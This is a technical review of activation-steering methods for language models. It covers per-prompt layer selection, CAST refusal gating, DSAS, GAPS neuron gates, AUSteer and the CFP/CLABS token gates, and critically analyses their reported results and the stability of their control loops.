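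Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, tried to rule this out. They tested two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B, on six yes/no personality datasets. Their oracle tries all 4,960 sets of three layers for each prompt. As a control, they steered each prompt with the best set for another prompt that had the same target answer. The prompt's own set did better on average for all six traits in both models.

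The control is inconclusive because the oracle had already compared every possible set on each prompt, so a set taken from another prompt could at best tie with the oracle's choice. The result would be the same if the best set varied only because of random quirks of wording.

Their predictor provides better evidence, because it has to choose before it sees how steering turns out. It resembles W2S but learns from the effects of all 32 layers on each training prompt, so it can learn that two layers are nearly as good as each other. Nelwan and Wicaksono report that it recovers 93% of the oracle's improvement in Llama-3 and 65% in Aya. These percentages measure improvement over no steering, and a good fixed set would also recover much of it. The value of adaptation is the gap between the best fixed choice and the oracle:

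| Model | Measure | Fixed | Predicted | Oracle | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | steerability | 1.26 | 1.50 | about 1.95 | 35% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | steerability | 1.49 | 1.68 | about 2.78 | 14% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | percentage points | 24.1 | 30.3 | 32.5 | 73% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | percentage points | 14.6 | 15.1 | 21.7 | 6% |

The first two rows use the CAA results from Gadgil and colleagues and apply their 55% and 86% to the fixed-layer averages, so the oracle scores are approximate. The last two rows average the six traits in Nelwan and Wicaksono and show how much steering raised the probability of the target answer on prompts where the unsteered model gave it less than 99%. Prediction closed most of the gap in Llama-3 and almost none in Aya, where some traits had as few as 8 such prompts.

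The last two rows may also overstate the value of adapting the layers. The fixed set consists of the three layers that work best individually, which may not be the best combination of three. The oracle can also steer less by choosing a layer near the bottom of the network, where the vector has almost no effect. It did so for 33% of these prompts in Llama-3 and 61% in Aya. Part of its advantage therefore comes from adapting the amount of steering.

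Steering at a single layer avoids both problems. Across all test prompts for Llama-3, the average probability of the target answer was 77.6% without steering, 85.3% at the best fixed layer, 87.0% at the predicted layer and 87.5% with the oracle. Steering at the best fixed layer therefore gained 7.7 points, and adapting the layer to each prompt could add at most another 2.2. In Aya, the oracle's advantage was about 1 point or less on every trait, and on some traits the predictor did worse than the best fixed layer.

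Adapting the layers to each prompt mattered more when the method steered at three layers. In Llama-3, the fixed set lowered the average to 81.9%, while the predicted sets raised it to about 94%.

### What the predictor may be learning

The steerability bias that Tan and colleagues found may explain some of these gains. In the dataset on wanting allies, a model that wants allies should answer "Yes" to "I work best with others who share my goal" and "No" to "I hate helping others". If a vector at some layer pushes the model towards the word "Yes", it makes the target answer more likely for the first statement and less likely for the second. The best layer would then depend on whether the target answer is "Yes" or "No".

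Nelwan and Wicaksono found this pattern in Llama-3. Where the fixed set lowered the probability of the target answer on "No" statements, it raised that probability by roughly 10 to 19 points on "Yes" statements. A separate classifier identified the target answer from the same embedding with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.949 for every trait and model. The layer predictor could therefore gain a good deal by separating the two groups of statements and learning suitable layers for each.

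That would still be a gain on these tests, but it might not carry over to ordinary requests, which have no "Yes" or "No" target. It would be useful to compare the full predictor with a selector that has only two fixed sets of layers, one for each target word. If the simpler selector did as well, most of the measured differences between prompts would come from the answer format.

For some prompts, no choice of layers corrects the answer. The unsteered model strongly favoured the wrong answer on 206 of Nelwan and Wicaksono's test prompts. On 155 of these, the steered model still favoured the wrong answer with every selector they tried, including the oracle.

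### Rewording and new behaviours

If rewording a question changes its best layer, a predictor based on meaning will often fail. Gadgil and colleagues came closest to testing this. They trained W2S on prompts without added instructions, then added one, such as "You subscribe to the moral philosophy of deontology" or its negation, either before the question or in the system message (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation).

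W2S beat the fixed layer on average in all 16 combinations of model, vector type and added text. With CAA in Llama, for example, it raised steerability from 1.140 to 1.674 when the user's message affirmed the behaviour, and from 1.028 to 1.172 when the message denied it. In Qwen, average steerability at the fixed layer was negative for narcissism and for openness under some of the added instructions, and W2S made both positive.

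These results show that the predictor's choices remain useful when the context changes, but not that each prompt's best layer stays the same, because the original question kept its wording and the experiment compared only the final scores. A direct test would be to write several paraphrases of each question, sweep the layers for each one and check whether the best layers agree. Choosing a layer on one wording and scoring it on another would also remove the oracle's advantage from fitting quirks of wording. Neither Gadgil and colleagues nor Nelwan and Wicaksono report such a test. Even repeating the same computation changed the oracle's choice on 3.0% of the steerable prompts in the second study, because rounding differences decided near-ties.

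It is also unknown whether one predictor could work for all behaviours. Both studies trained a separate predictor for each behaviour and model, and Nelwan and Wicaksono state that they did not test transfer to other tasks or models. A shared predictor for the 13 behaviours would have 5,200 training prompts instead of 400, which might ease the shortage of data. But it would also need the target behaviour as an input, because the best layer for making an answer more honest may differ from the best one for making it more polite, and the developer's goal can't be determined from the prompt alone.

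### Combining a fixed layer with an adaptive one

A selector can also keep a reliable fixed layer and add a second one for the current prompt. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to steer the Big Five personality traits. It chooses a fixed layer for each trait by steering slightly on neutral prompts and measuring how much the next-token probabilities change. At run time, it finds the layer where steering changes the current prompt's logits most, then steers at both layers, with weights of 0.8 for the fixed layer and 0.2 for the adaptive one.

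A language model rated how strongly each answer showed the trait, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the difference between steering towards and away from the trait, averaged over the five traits:

| Model | Fixed layer only | Adaptive layer only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.47 | 0.98 | 2.64 |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 2.06 | 1.60 | 2.80 |

The paper prints 1.8 for the adaptive layer in Gemma, but its scores for the five traits average 1.60.

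The adaptive layer alone did worse than the fixed layer in both models. For neuroticism in Llama-3, it produced a difference of only 0.2, compared with 1.75 for the fixed layer. The rule picks the layer where steering changes the logits most, whatever the direction, so that can be a layer where steering disrupts the answer without making it more neurotic. Bhandari and colleagues also found that the steering effect and general ability fell significantly when the adaptive layer's weight exceeded 30%.

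The combination did best on every trait in both models, but it steers at two layers while each alternative steers at one. The experiment didn't include a version with two fixed layers weighted 0.8 and 0.2, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from choosing the second layer for each prompt and how much from steering at a second layer at all.

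## How can neurons be selected anew at each generated token?

A rule that runs during generation has to use the hidden state the model has just computed. The simplest rules keep the layer and neurons fixed and decide only whether to steer, or how strongly, while GAPS also chooses the neurons.

### Gates that switch or scale the whole vector

In CAST, the method from Lee and colleagues, a refusal vector changes the behaviour and a condition vector c determines when to apply it. To find c, they run the model on harmful and harmless prompts, average the hidden states over each prompt's tokens and take the direction along which these averages vary most. At one chosen layer, the rule is then

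steer if sim(h, proj_c(h)) > θ

The projection proj_c(h) is the part of the hidden state h that lies along c. Cosine similarity, sim, is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. At some layers harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones, so the comparison there is "less than". A grid search finds the layer, the threshold θ and the direction of the comparison that best separate the training prompts. For Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the result was to use layer 7 and steer whenever the similarity fell below 0.048.

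Lee and colleagues built the condition from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless instruction. They tested it on 450 other harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. The table covers four of their seven models and shows the percentage of prompts each one refused.

| Model | Harmful: no steering | Harmful: always steered | Harmful: CAST | Harmless: no steering | Harmless: always steered | Harmless: CAST |
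|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |

Under constant steering, the seven models refused between 46% and 99% of harmless requests. With CAST, none refused more than 6.8%, but six of the seven also refused fewer harmful prompts than under constant steering, by 7 to 16 percentage points.

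CAST's condition can in principle trigger on generated text, but Lee and colleagues' implementation checks it only once, during the first forward pass over the prompt, and so acts as a per-prompt gate.

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, make a new decision at every token and replace the switch with a sliding scale. Their method, DSAS, trains a probe at each steered layer to estimate the probability p(h) that an activation comes from unwanted text. If the underlying method adds a vector, the rule is

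h′ = h + p(h) · α · v

A token with a probability of 0.9 gets nine times the push of a token with a probability of 0.1.

The probes are trained on only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. Because nobody has labelled which tokens make a sentence toxic, each probe is trained on the average activation of a whole sentence but then scores single tokens. This mismatch could make the probes better at recognising toxic passages than at finding the words responsible. An experiment with an image generator gives some support for this. DSAS mostly limited blurring to pictures that contained a chosen object, such as a banana, but it typically failed to blur only the object.

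For text, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used prompts designed to provoke toxic completions. They varied the steering strength and chose the value that gave the lowest toxicity rate while raising perplexity by no more than 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by no more than 3%.

| Toxic completions (%) | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.50 | 18.53 | 29.39 |
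| CAST | 11.46 | 14.07 | 11.13 |
| CAA | 13.67 | 4.51 | 14.19 |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.64 | 3.48 | 9.79 |
| ITI | 16.50 | 6.97 | 18.76 |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.79 | 3.17 | 13.84 |

DSAS also reduced toxicity when added to LinEAS, which learns its intervention by training through the whole network. This means DSAS lowered toxicity in all nine pairings of method and model. Its advantage over CAST is less consistent, since on both Qwen models CAST produced less toxic text than ITI with DSAS. If a probe cannot tell the two kinds of text apart, its output stays near 0.5 and DSAS becomes ordinary steering at about half strength.

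### Choosing the neurons

CAST and DSAS apply the entire steering vector or a scaled copy of it. GAPS, from Fereidouni and colleagues, uses one of these methods as a token gate and also multiplies the vector by two masks, one computed before deployment and one recomputed at every token.

The static gate uses the AUROC, another name for the ROC-AUC, with the unwanted examples as the first set. A value near 0 is as informative as a value near 1, because a neuron can be lower on unwanted text instead of higher. Even a useless neuron will stray from 0.5 by chance in a finite sample. With N_u unwanted and N_w wanted examples, the standard deviation of that chance variation is

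σ₀ = √((N_u + N_w + 1) / (12 · N_u · N_w))

and the gate keeps a neuron if

|AUROC − 0.5| > 7σ₀

With 700 examples of each kind of text, the static gate keeps neurons with an AUROC below 0.39 or above 0.61. With 5,000 of each, it keeps those below about 0.46 or above about 0.54. The gate therefore selects neurons with reliable evidence of a difference, however small. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.55 would fail in the smaller sample and pass in the larger one, although it separates the two kinds of text poorly in both.

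The dynamic gate compares the neuron's current value x with the two bell curves, or Gaussians, that Fereidouni and colleagues fitted to its unwanted and wanted examples. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that x came from unwanted text:

P(unwanted | x) = N(x; μ_u, σ_u²) / [N(x; μ_u, σ_u²) + N(x; μ_w, σ_w²)]

N(x; μ, σ²) is the height at x of a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². The gate steers the neuron if this probability is greater than 1/2, that is, if the unwanted curve is the higher one at x.

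Suppose a neuron has a mean of 2 on unwanted text and 0 on wanted text, with a variance of 1 on both. The curves cross at 1, halfway between the means, so the gate steers the neuron only when its value is above 1. The probability that the text is unwanted is 73% at a value of 1.5 and 27% at 0.5. The steering vector's entry for this neuron is the wanted mean minus the unwanted mean, or −2. With a strength of 1 and the token gate fully open, a value of 1.5 becomes −0.5, and a value of 0.5 doesn't change.

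The two curves cross at 1 whatever variance they share, but the variance determines how often the gate is wrong. With a variance of 1, about 16% of values on wanted text lie above 1 and are steered by mistake, and the gate misses the same share of values on unwanted text. A neuron with this variance is a good one, with an AUROC of 0.92. For a neuron that only just passes the static gate, with an AUROC of 0.61, the same calculation gives an accuracy of about 58%.

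*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) proposed linking a concept to a range of a neuron's values instead of to the whole neuron. Fereidouni and colleagues turn this idea into a simpler dynamic rule, the range gate, which steers a neuron if its value lies within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean for unwanted text. For the example neuron, that range is −0.5 to 4.5. It includes 0, the most typical value for wanted text, so the gate would steer many values that need no correction.

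### What each gate contributes

Fereidouni and colleagues tested GAPS at layer 15 of Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 1.7B, whose hidden states have 2,560 and 2,048 neurons, respectively. For toxicity, they collected activations from 5,000 toxic and 5,000 harmless prompts. They then generated ten completions for each of 500 other toxic prompts and used a classifier to count the toxic completions. For concept removal, they tried to stop the models from mentioning football, clouds, babies, churches, books, flowers or balloons, using 700 sentences with the concept and 700 without. They used GPT-4o-mini to check 1,000 completions per concept for mentions.

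To keep capability loss comparable, they varied the steering strength and reported the best result that raised perplexity by at most 5% and lowered the probability of correct MMLU answers by at most 3%. The table gives the percentage of toxic completions and, for concept removal, the concept's frequency as a percentage of its frequency without steering. Lower is better for both.

| Task and model | Token gate | Token gate only | With static gate | With dynamic gate | With both |
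|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Gemma-3 | CAST | 3.70 | 2.78 | 3.06 | 2.14 |
| Toxicity, Gemma-3 | DSAS | 3.52 | 2.06 | 1.26 | 0.48 |
| Toxicity, Qwen-3 | CAST | 3.56 | 3.20 | 2.16 | 2.12 |
| Toxicity, Qwen-3 | DSAS | 4.06 | 3.18 | 1.86 | 2.32 |
| Concepts, Gemma-3 | CAST | 64.66 | 69.88 | 46.36 | 49.45 |
| Concepts, Gemma-3 | DSAS | 67.96 | 71.28 | 56.20 | 53.05 |
| Concepts, Qwen-3 | CAST | 66.78 | 62.36 | 61.83 | 61.35 |
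| Concepts, Qwen-3 | DSAS | 66.38 | 63.94 | 60.36 | 59.24 |

Without steering, 6.52% of Gemma-3's completions were toxic. DSAS alone reduced this to 3.52%, and adding both neuron gates reduced it to 0.48% (24 of 5,000 completions).

The dynamic gate beat the static gate in seven of the eight settings, all except toxicity on Gemma-3 with CAST. On average, adding the dynamic gate to the token gate lowered toxicity by 1.6 percentage points and the concept score by 10.3. Then adding the static gate lowered them by only another 0.3 and 0.4 points. In two settings, the dynamic gate did better without the static gate: toxicity on Qwen-3 with DSAS (1.86% against 2.32%) and concept removal on Gemma-3 with CAST (46.36% against 49.45%). Without the dynamic gate, the static gate made concept removal on Gemma-3 worse with either token gate.

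Recomputing the mask at every token is not enough to produce these gains. The range gate also recomputes it at every token, but it did worse than the dynamic gate in all eight settings and worse than no neuron gate in five. On Gemma-3 with DSAS, for example, the range gate raised the concept score from 67.96% to 75.76%.

The methods are also "matched" only by shared limits on perplexity and MMLU, so some methods in a row may come closer to those limits than others. Gemma-3 had a perplexity of 16.54 at 0.48% toxicity, compared with 15.29 at 1.26% and 16.06 without steering. Some of the drop from 1.26% to 0.48% may therefore come from accepting higher perplexity. Plots over the full range of steering strengths are better evidence for GAPS, since its perplexity is equal to or lower than that of its token gate at the same toxicity. Repeating the toxicity test at layer 18 gave the same ordering.

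Fereidouni and colleagues chose the static gate's cutoff, 7σ₀, using the same setting that produced the 0.48%. This probably matters little, because cutoffs from 5σ₀ to 9σ₀ gave between 0.40% and 0.70%, all well below the 1.26% from the dynamic gate alone.

It is harder to tell whether choosing neurons is what helps. Fewer neurons should pass the dynamic gate on harmless text, which weakens the overall steering, much as DSAS does when it lowers its scale. Part of the gate's success could therefore come from a better decision about when and how strongly to steer. Scaling the entire vector by the share of neurons that pass the gate at each token would test this. If that worked as well, the identity of the neurons would matter less than the results suggest. The ablation does not include this control. It also has no version with the neuron gates alone, so it isn't clear whether GAPS still needs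 CAST or DSAS.

### When the dynamic gate's assumptions fail

The cutoff of 1/2 assumes that unwanted and wanted text are equally likely before the neuron's value is considered. In most deployments, wanted text is far more common. If one token in ten is unwanted, 63% of the example neuron's values above 1 come from wanted text. Accounting for this would raise the threshold from 1 to about 2.1, which is above the mean for unwanted text, so the gate would miss more than half of the unwanted values. The token gate reduces the problem by removing many wanted tokens first, so the prior should reflect the proportion of unwanted tokens among those that CAST or DSAS lets through. Fereidouni and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and suggest a lower prior for unwanted text when use is mostly harmless, but they did not test one.

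The evidence for Gaussian activations comes largely from Haider and colleagues, who examined Llama-3.2-3B on five datasets labelled by sentiment, emotion or topic. For between 91% and nearly 100% of neurons, the cumulative distribution of activations stayed within 10 percentage points of a normal curve. Average skewness (a measure of asymmetry) was close to zero, although neurons skewed in opposite directions could cancel out. Average kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, ranged from 3.2 to 4.0, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. These results make the approximation plausible, but they don't cover toxicity or the two models that Fereidouni and colleagues steered.

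The fitted curve would poorly describe a neuron whose values form two clusters. If insults raise a neuron's value to 4 and threats leave it at 0, the curve for toxic text peaks at 2, where there may be hardly any toxic text. With 5,000 examples per class, comparing the fitted curves with histograms should be feasible.

Unequal variances can make the gate steer values it should leave alone, even if both curves are Gaussian. Suppose the example neuron has a standard deviation of 2 on unwanted text and 1 on wanted text. The unwanted curve is then the higher of the two above about 1.24 and, because its tails are wider, also below about −2.57. A value of −3 therefore counts as unwanted, and steering moves it to −5, further from both means. In this example, the mistake would affect only about 1% of unwanted values and 0.5% of wanted ones. The gate could avoid it by steering only values on the unwanted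 side of the wanted mean.

Judging neurons one at a time discards information they carry together. If there are ten independent neurons like the one in the example, nine could have a value of 0 and one a value of 1.5. Together, these values favour wanted text by about 24 million to one, but the gate still steers the tenth neuron unless CAST or DSAS stops it. A neuron's value can also be high for an unrelated reason. When Haider and colleagues listed the 30% most active neurons in GPT-2 for positive and for negative film reviews, the two lists overlapped by more than 60%.

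The gate can also separate correlated neurons. Suppose two neurons almost always have nearly equal values, and their current values are 1.2 and 0.9. The gate moves the first to −0.8 and leaves the second at 0.9, a combination that rarely occurs. Dense steering would move them to −0.8 and −1.1, a larger change that keeps them close together. Altering fewer neurons therefore doesn't always keep the hidden state closer to normal. The perplexity results suggest that such mismatches did little harm on ordinary text in these tests.

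GAPS also treats each token separately, whereas *Right Token, Right Time* proposes gates that take the course of the text so far into account.

### A short fixed list, scaled at every token

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, also argue that steering whole vectors mixes useful and harmful changes. Without steering, Llama2-7B-Chat answered 70.52% of the yes/no questions in BoolQ correctly. Steering all 128 coordinates of one attention head's output with SADI raised this to 73.70%, while steering only coordinate 84 raised it to 74.53%. Steering other coordinates lowered accuracy. Coordinate 84 was the best of about 32 they tried, so some of its lead over SADI may be luck.

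Their method, AUSteer, selects its coordinates from pairs of examples, typically the same question with a correct and an incorrect answer. For each coordinate, it counts the share of pairs in which the value is higher with the correct answer and the share in which it is lower, and uses the larger share r as the score. This resembles the AUROC, except that it compares only matched examples. AUSteer ranks coordinates across all layers, keeps at most 100 and changes each one's value x during generation:

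x′ = x + γx

γ is α · r if the value tends to be higher with correct answers and −α · r if it tends to be lower.

AUSteer therefore uses the same list of coordinates for every input in a task, as AurA does, and only the size of the change depends on the input, as in SADI. Few coordinates were shared between tasks, so a model that handles several tasks would need to identify the current task before loading the right list.

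AUSteer changes few coordinates, but the changes can be large. In the main experiments, α ranged from 8 to 100. With α = 8 and r = 0.8, AUSteer multiplies a promoted coordinate by 7.4 and a suppressed one by −5.4. At these strengths, the update preserves the activation's sign only for promoted coordinates, although Feng and colleagues describe it as sign-preserving.

AUSteer has two versions, one that steers attention heads and one that steers the feed-forward network. The better of the two beat SADI on all three main models when results were averaged over five tests of reasoning and mathematics.

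| Average accuracy (%) | No steering | SADI | AUSteer, heads | AUSteer, feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 56.01 | 59.49 | 59.64 | 61.34 |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 78.21 | 82.05 | 82.83 | 83.96 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.64 | 80.80 | 83.21 | 81.50 |

An ablation of the feed-forward version on Gemma2-9B-it tested the choice of coordinates and the scaling separately. Replacing the chosen coordinates with random ones lowered the average from 83.96% to 79.08%, barely above the unsteered model. Keeping the chosen coordinates but adding a constant vector lowered it to 82.05%. Most of the benefit came from a good fixed list of coordinates, and adapting the size of the change to the input added about 2 points. Feng and colleagues did not test a list that changes with the input.

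Fereidouni and colleagues showed that the dynamic gate in GAPS usually beats its static gate, but they did not compare it with a short list of the most informative neurons. The static gate removes only neurons without a reliable signal, while AUSteer's lists contained between 2 and 100 coordinates, depending on the model and task. A fairer test would be to steer AUSteer's coordinates with and without the dynamic gate, choosing the best strength for each version under the same limits on perplexity and MMLU.

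## Why can online selection become unstable, and what steadies it?

A method that decides at every token makes hundreds of decisions per answer, and each one can change the text that later decisions depend on. It can therefore fail in ways that a fixed site cannot:

| Failure | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid switching | A score hovers near its threshold, so steering turns on and off | Follows from the rule, but its harm is unmeasured |
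| Feedback | Steering alters the states that the gate reads next | Derived from a simplified model, not observed |
| Late reaction | The gate detects a problem after the model has written it | Measured directly |
| Misfiring | New inputs have different scores from the calibration data | Indirect, from thresholds that suit one model or dataset better than another |

Most of the evidence comes from methods that keep the layer and direction fixed and select only the tokens to steer. GAPS also selects neurons, each with its own threshold, so the same problems could arise in many neurons at once.

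### Rapid switching near a threshold

Suppose a gate steers whenever a score is below 0.3, and the scores for six tokens are the ones in the first row of this table:

| Score | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | on | off | on | off | on | off |
| Two thresholds | on | on | on | on | on | off |
| Smooth gate | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

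With one threshold, the gate changes state at every token, although the first, third and fifth scores are almost the same as the second. A gate with two thresholds turns on below 0.3, turns off above 0.7 and otherwise keeps its previous state. It switches off only once in this example, but it steers five tokens instead of three.

*Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses these two thresholds in models that answer questions about images. Such models sometimes change their answer after a tiny change to the image, such as slightly different exposure. The method weakens the part of the hidden state associated with these changes. Its score is the gap between the two highest next-token probabilities, so a low score means that the two most likely tokens have similar probabilities.

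Gated steering outperformed steering at every token in all six comparisons, by 1.5 to 9.0 points on a measure that combines restoring changed answers with preserving unchanged ones. This supports gating but doesn't isolate the benefit of the second threshold. The gate's score is also an imprecise guide to where the altered image changed the model's prediction. About 93% of the tokens where the prediction changed had a score below 0.3, compared with 12% of other tokens. But the other tokens are far more common, so only about one in five tokens with a score below 0.3 marked a changed prediction.

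A smooth gate, like the one in DSAS, avoids the jumps of a hard threshold like CAST's. The last row of the table uses

g = 1 / (1 + exp((score − 0.3) / 0.1))

where 0.3 is the threshold and 0.1 is the temperature, which sets how gradually the gate opens. A small change in the score now causes only a small change in steering strength. *Dr. No* (2026), a method that makes models for images and text more willing to decline a question, uses a similar curve with an optional minimum, so that some steering always remains. It computes the gate once per input, which rules out switching between tokens altogether.

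Rapid switching may do little harm in itself. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that steers each token with probability p, regardless of the text. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering a random half of the tokens kept over 95% of the toxicity reduction achieved by steering all of them. For fear and sadness, random steering needed p = 0.7 to keep over 75% of the effect.

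On Gemma 2 2B, Eshraghi and colleagues found that perplexity rose steadily with the share of steered tokens and was highest when they steered every token, which involves no switching. This suggests that switching is not the main cause of damage. If it were, perplexity should peak near p = 0.5, the probability of steering each token at which a random gate switches most often. The larger risk from a score that hovers near the threshold is probably that the gate skips a token that needed steering.

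### How steering feeds back into the gate

A gate may turn off when steering moves the text towards the target, then turn on again after the unsteered text drifts away. The gates in *Right Token, Right Time* read the hidden state at layer 16 just before steering changes it there. Steering at one token alters only the later layers, so it can affect the gate's next reading only by changing which token the model writes. It may therefore have no effect on the gate's readings for many tokens and change them abruptly at a few.

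When several layers are steered, feedback also occurs within a single token. Injections in earlier layers change the states that later gates take as input, just as they can make layer scores outdated. Making one decision for all layers avoids this feedback.

Feedback also complicates calibration. If steering makes later tokens more aligned with the target, a gate with a threshold tuned on unsteered text will trigger less often than planned. *Right Token, Right Time* therefore tunes every gate with steering on. Its appendix gives the opposite reason, that each intervention lowers later alignment. Lower alignment would make the gates trigger more often, and this explanation conflicts with the paper's own model of feedback.

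### CFP and CLABS

The paper introduces two gates that measure how well the current hidden state aligns with a direction representing the desired behaviour. The direction comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into many features, of which only a few are active at once. The method finds the ten features that are most active in 200 examples of the target behaviour relative to 200 neutral texts, then adds their directions and scales the sum to length 1. To suppress a behaviour, the gates use the reverse of this direction. The alignment at token t is the dot product ⟨h_t, u⟩, where h_t is the hidden state and u is the resulting direction.

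Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP) steers the least aligned tokens:

steer if ⟨h_t, u⟩ ≤ τ

A search on separate prompts sets τ so that the gate steers the desired share of tokens. CFP has no memory of earlier tokens, so it responds the same way to a brief dip in alignment as to the latest token of a long drift.

Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS) adds a running average of recent errors:

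1. Standardize the alignment: ŝ_t = (⟨h_t, u⟩ − μ) / σ
2. Compute the error, the distance below a setpoint s*: e_t = s* − ŝ_t
3. Update the running average: ē_t = (1 − β) ē_(t−1) + β e_t
4. Compute the steering probability: p_t = p₀ + κ_p e_t + κ_i ē_t, limited to between 0 and 1
5. Steer the token with probability p_t

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the alignment on calibration data. The proportional gain κ_p sets the response to the current error, and the integral gain κ_i the response to its average. Tuning p₀ keeps the gate within its budget. This is a proportional-integral controller, a standard design in engineering, except that older errors count for less. The experiments use s* = 0.75, κ_p = 1, κ_i = 0.2 and β = 0.2, so the average covers roughly the last five tokens.

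Suppose the current error is 0.5. If the previous errors were zero, the running average is 0.1 and the steering probability is p₀ + 0.52. If the error has been 0.5 for a long time, the running average is also 0.5 and the probability is p₀ + 0.60. At these settings, the current error adds 50 percentage points to the probability and the running average adds between 2 and 10.

### When the loop is stable

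To analyse the feedback, the paper assumes that alignment responds to steering in a simple linear way:

ŝ_(t+1) = φ ŝ_t + (1 − φ) b + g m_t + noise

The persistence φ is the share of the current alignment that carries over to the next token. The steering gain g is the amount that steering one token adds to the next token's alignment. Finally, b is the level where alignment settles without steering, and m_t is 1 if the gate steers token t and 0 otherwise.

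Leaving out the noise and measuring errors from the level at which they settle, the model gives

e_(t+1) = a e_t − g κ_i ē_t, with a = φ − g κ_p

The errors settle if

0 ≤ a < 1 and 0 ≤ g κ_i < (2 − β)(1 + a) / β

With noise, they fluctuate around that level by a limited amount instead of settling exactly. The example below uses invented values, φ = 0.8 and g = 0.5, and leaves out the integral term:

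| κ_p | a | Successive errors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1, 0.6, 0.36, 0.22 | Errors shrink |
| 2 | −0.2 | 1, −0.2, 0.04, −0.01 | Errors alternate and shrink |
| 4 | −1.2 | 1, −1.2, 1.44, −1.73 | Errors alternate and grow |

With a proportional gain of 4, each correction overshoots by more than the previous error, so the errors grow until the steering probability reaches 0 or 1, where the linear model no longer applies. Adding the integral term doesn't help, because once a falls below −1, the system is unstable for every κ_i of zero or more.

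The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A gain of 2 violates it because a is then negative, but the errors still shrink. The proof requires a to be non-negative because this gives a simpler rule and prevents the proportional term from reversing the error.

The integral term reduces the error that remains after the loop settles:

e_final = [(1 − φ)(s* − b) − g p₀] / [1 − φ + g(κ_p + κ_i)]

If b = 0, s* = 0.75 and p₀ = 0.1, this error is 0.50 with both gains at zero, 0.25 with κ_p = 0.4 alone, and 0.17 with both κ_p and κ_i at 0.4. It never reaches zero because the running average discounts old errors. The formula compares controllers with the same p₀, but the experiments change p₀ along with the gains to keep the budget constant, so the formula can't predict which controller will steer best.

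The stability result may also have little bearing on CLABS as tested, because it applies only while the steering probability stays strictly between 0 and 1. With κ_p = 1, a change of one standard deviation in alignment moves the probability across that whole range. If alignment is roughly normally distributed, at most about 38% of tokens can fall inside the range, ignoring the small effect of memory. At the rest, the gate is fully on or fully off. The limits at 0 and 1 keep the probability bounded, but it could still switch repeatedly between them. The experiments measure behaviour and text quality, not this switching.

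### What the gates achieve at equal budgets

*Right Token, Right Time* compares the gates on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with three targets: less toxicity, more fear and more sadness. Only the choice of tokens differs between gates, so the experiment doesn't test the selection of neurons or layers.

One control is random steering. Two others use entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. One steers when entropy is high, and the other when it rises sharply. Both rely on the previous step's probabilities, so they react one token late. A fourth control steers the tokens that the sparse autoencoder reconstructs most accurately.

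CFP and CLABS changed behaviour more than every control in all six combinations of model and target. At the smallest budgets, their effect was two to three times that of the random and entropy gates. The results converged as the budget grew, because gates that steer nearly every token must steer nearly the same ones. The share of tokens steered stayed within 0.04 of the intended share, so unequal token counts don't explain the larger effects of CFP and CLABS.

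Steering the same number of tokens can still produce different amounts of change. After steering, the method limits the state's component along the steering direction to between 0 and 40. In Gemma, the push for fear is 30, so a token that starts at 5 can take the full push, but one that starts at 35 can rise by only 5. CFP favours tokens with low values, so it probably makes larger changes per steered token than random selection, which may explain some of its advantage.

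The paper also tested whether steering damaged ordinary answers. The table gives the perplexity of Gemma's answers to instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, under steering against toxicity:

| Gate | 20% of tokens | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.6 | 30.2 | 39.9 |
| High entropy | 24.8 | 28.1 | 36.2 |
| Rise in entropy | 25.1 | 29.4 | 38.7 |
| CFP | 23.1 | 24.5 | 27.8 |
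| CLABS | 22.8 | 23.9 | 26.5 |

Perplexity was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 with steering at every token. Two language model judges preferred the answers with CFP and CLABS to the unsteered ones in 51% to 57% of comparisons. Steering Gemma towards fear gave worse results. At a 50% budget, the judges preferred the answers with CLABS only 45% to 46% of the time, although perplexity was just 25.4.

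The perplexity of 26.5 at an 80% budget is surprisingly low. Steering every token raised perplexity by 18.2, so if 80% of tokens were steered, the remaining fifth would have to account for 14.7 of that increase. CFP and CLABS may instead have steered far fewer than 80% of the tokens. Their thresholds were set on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, and ordinary instructions should produce fewer poorly aligned tokens. The reported shares of steered tokens are for the prompts used to test behaviour, not for AlpacaEval.

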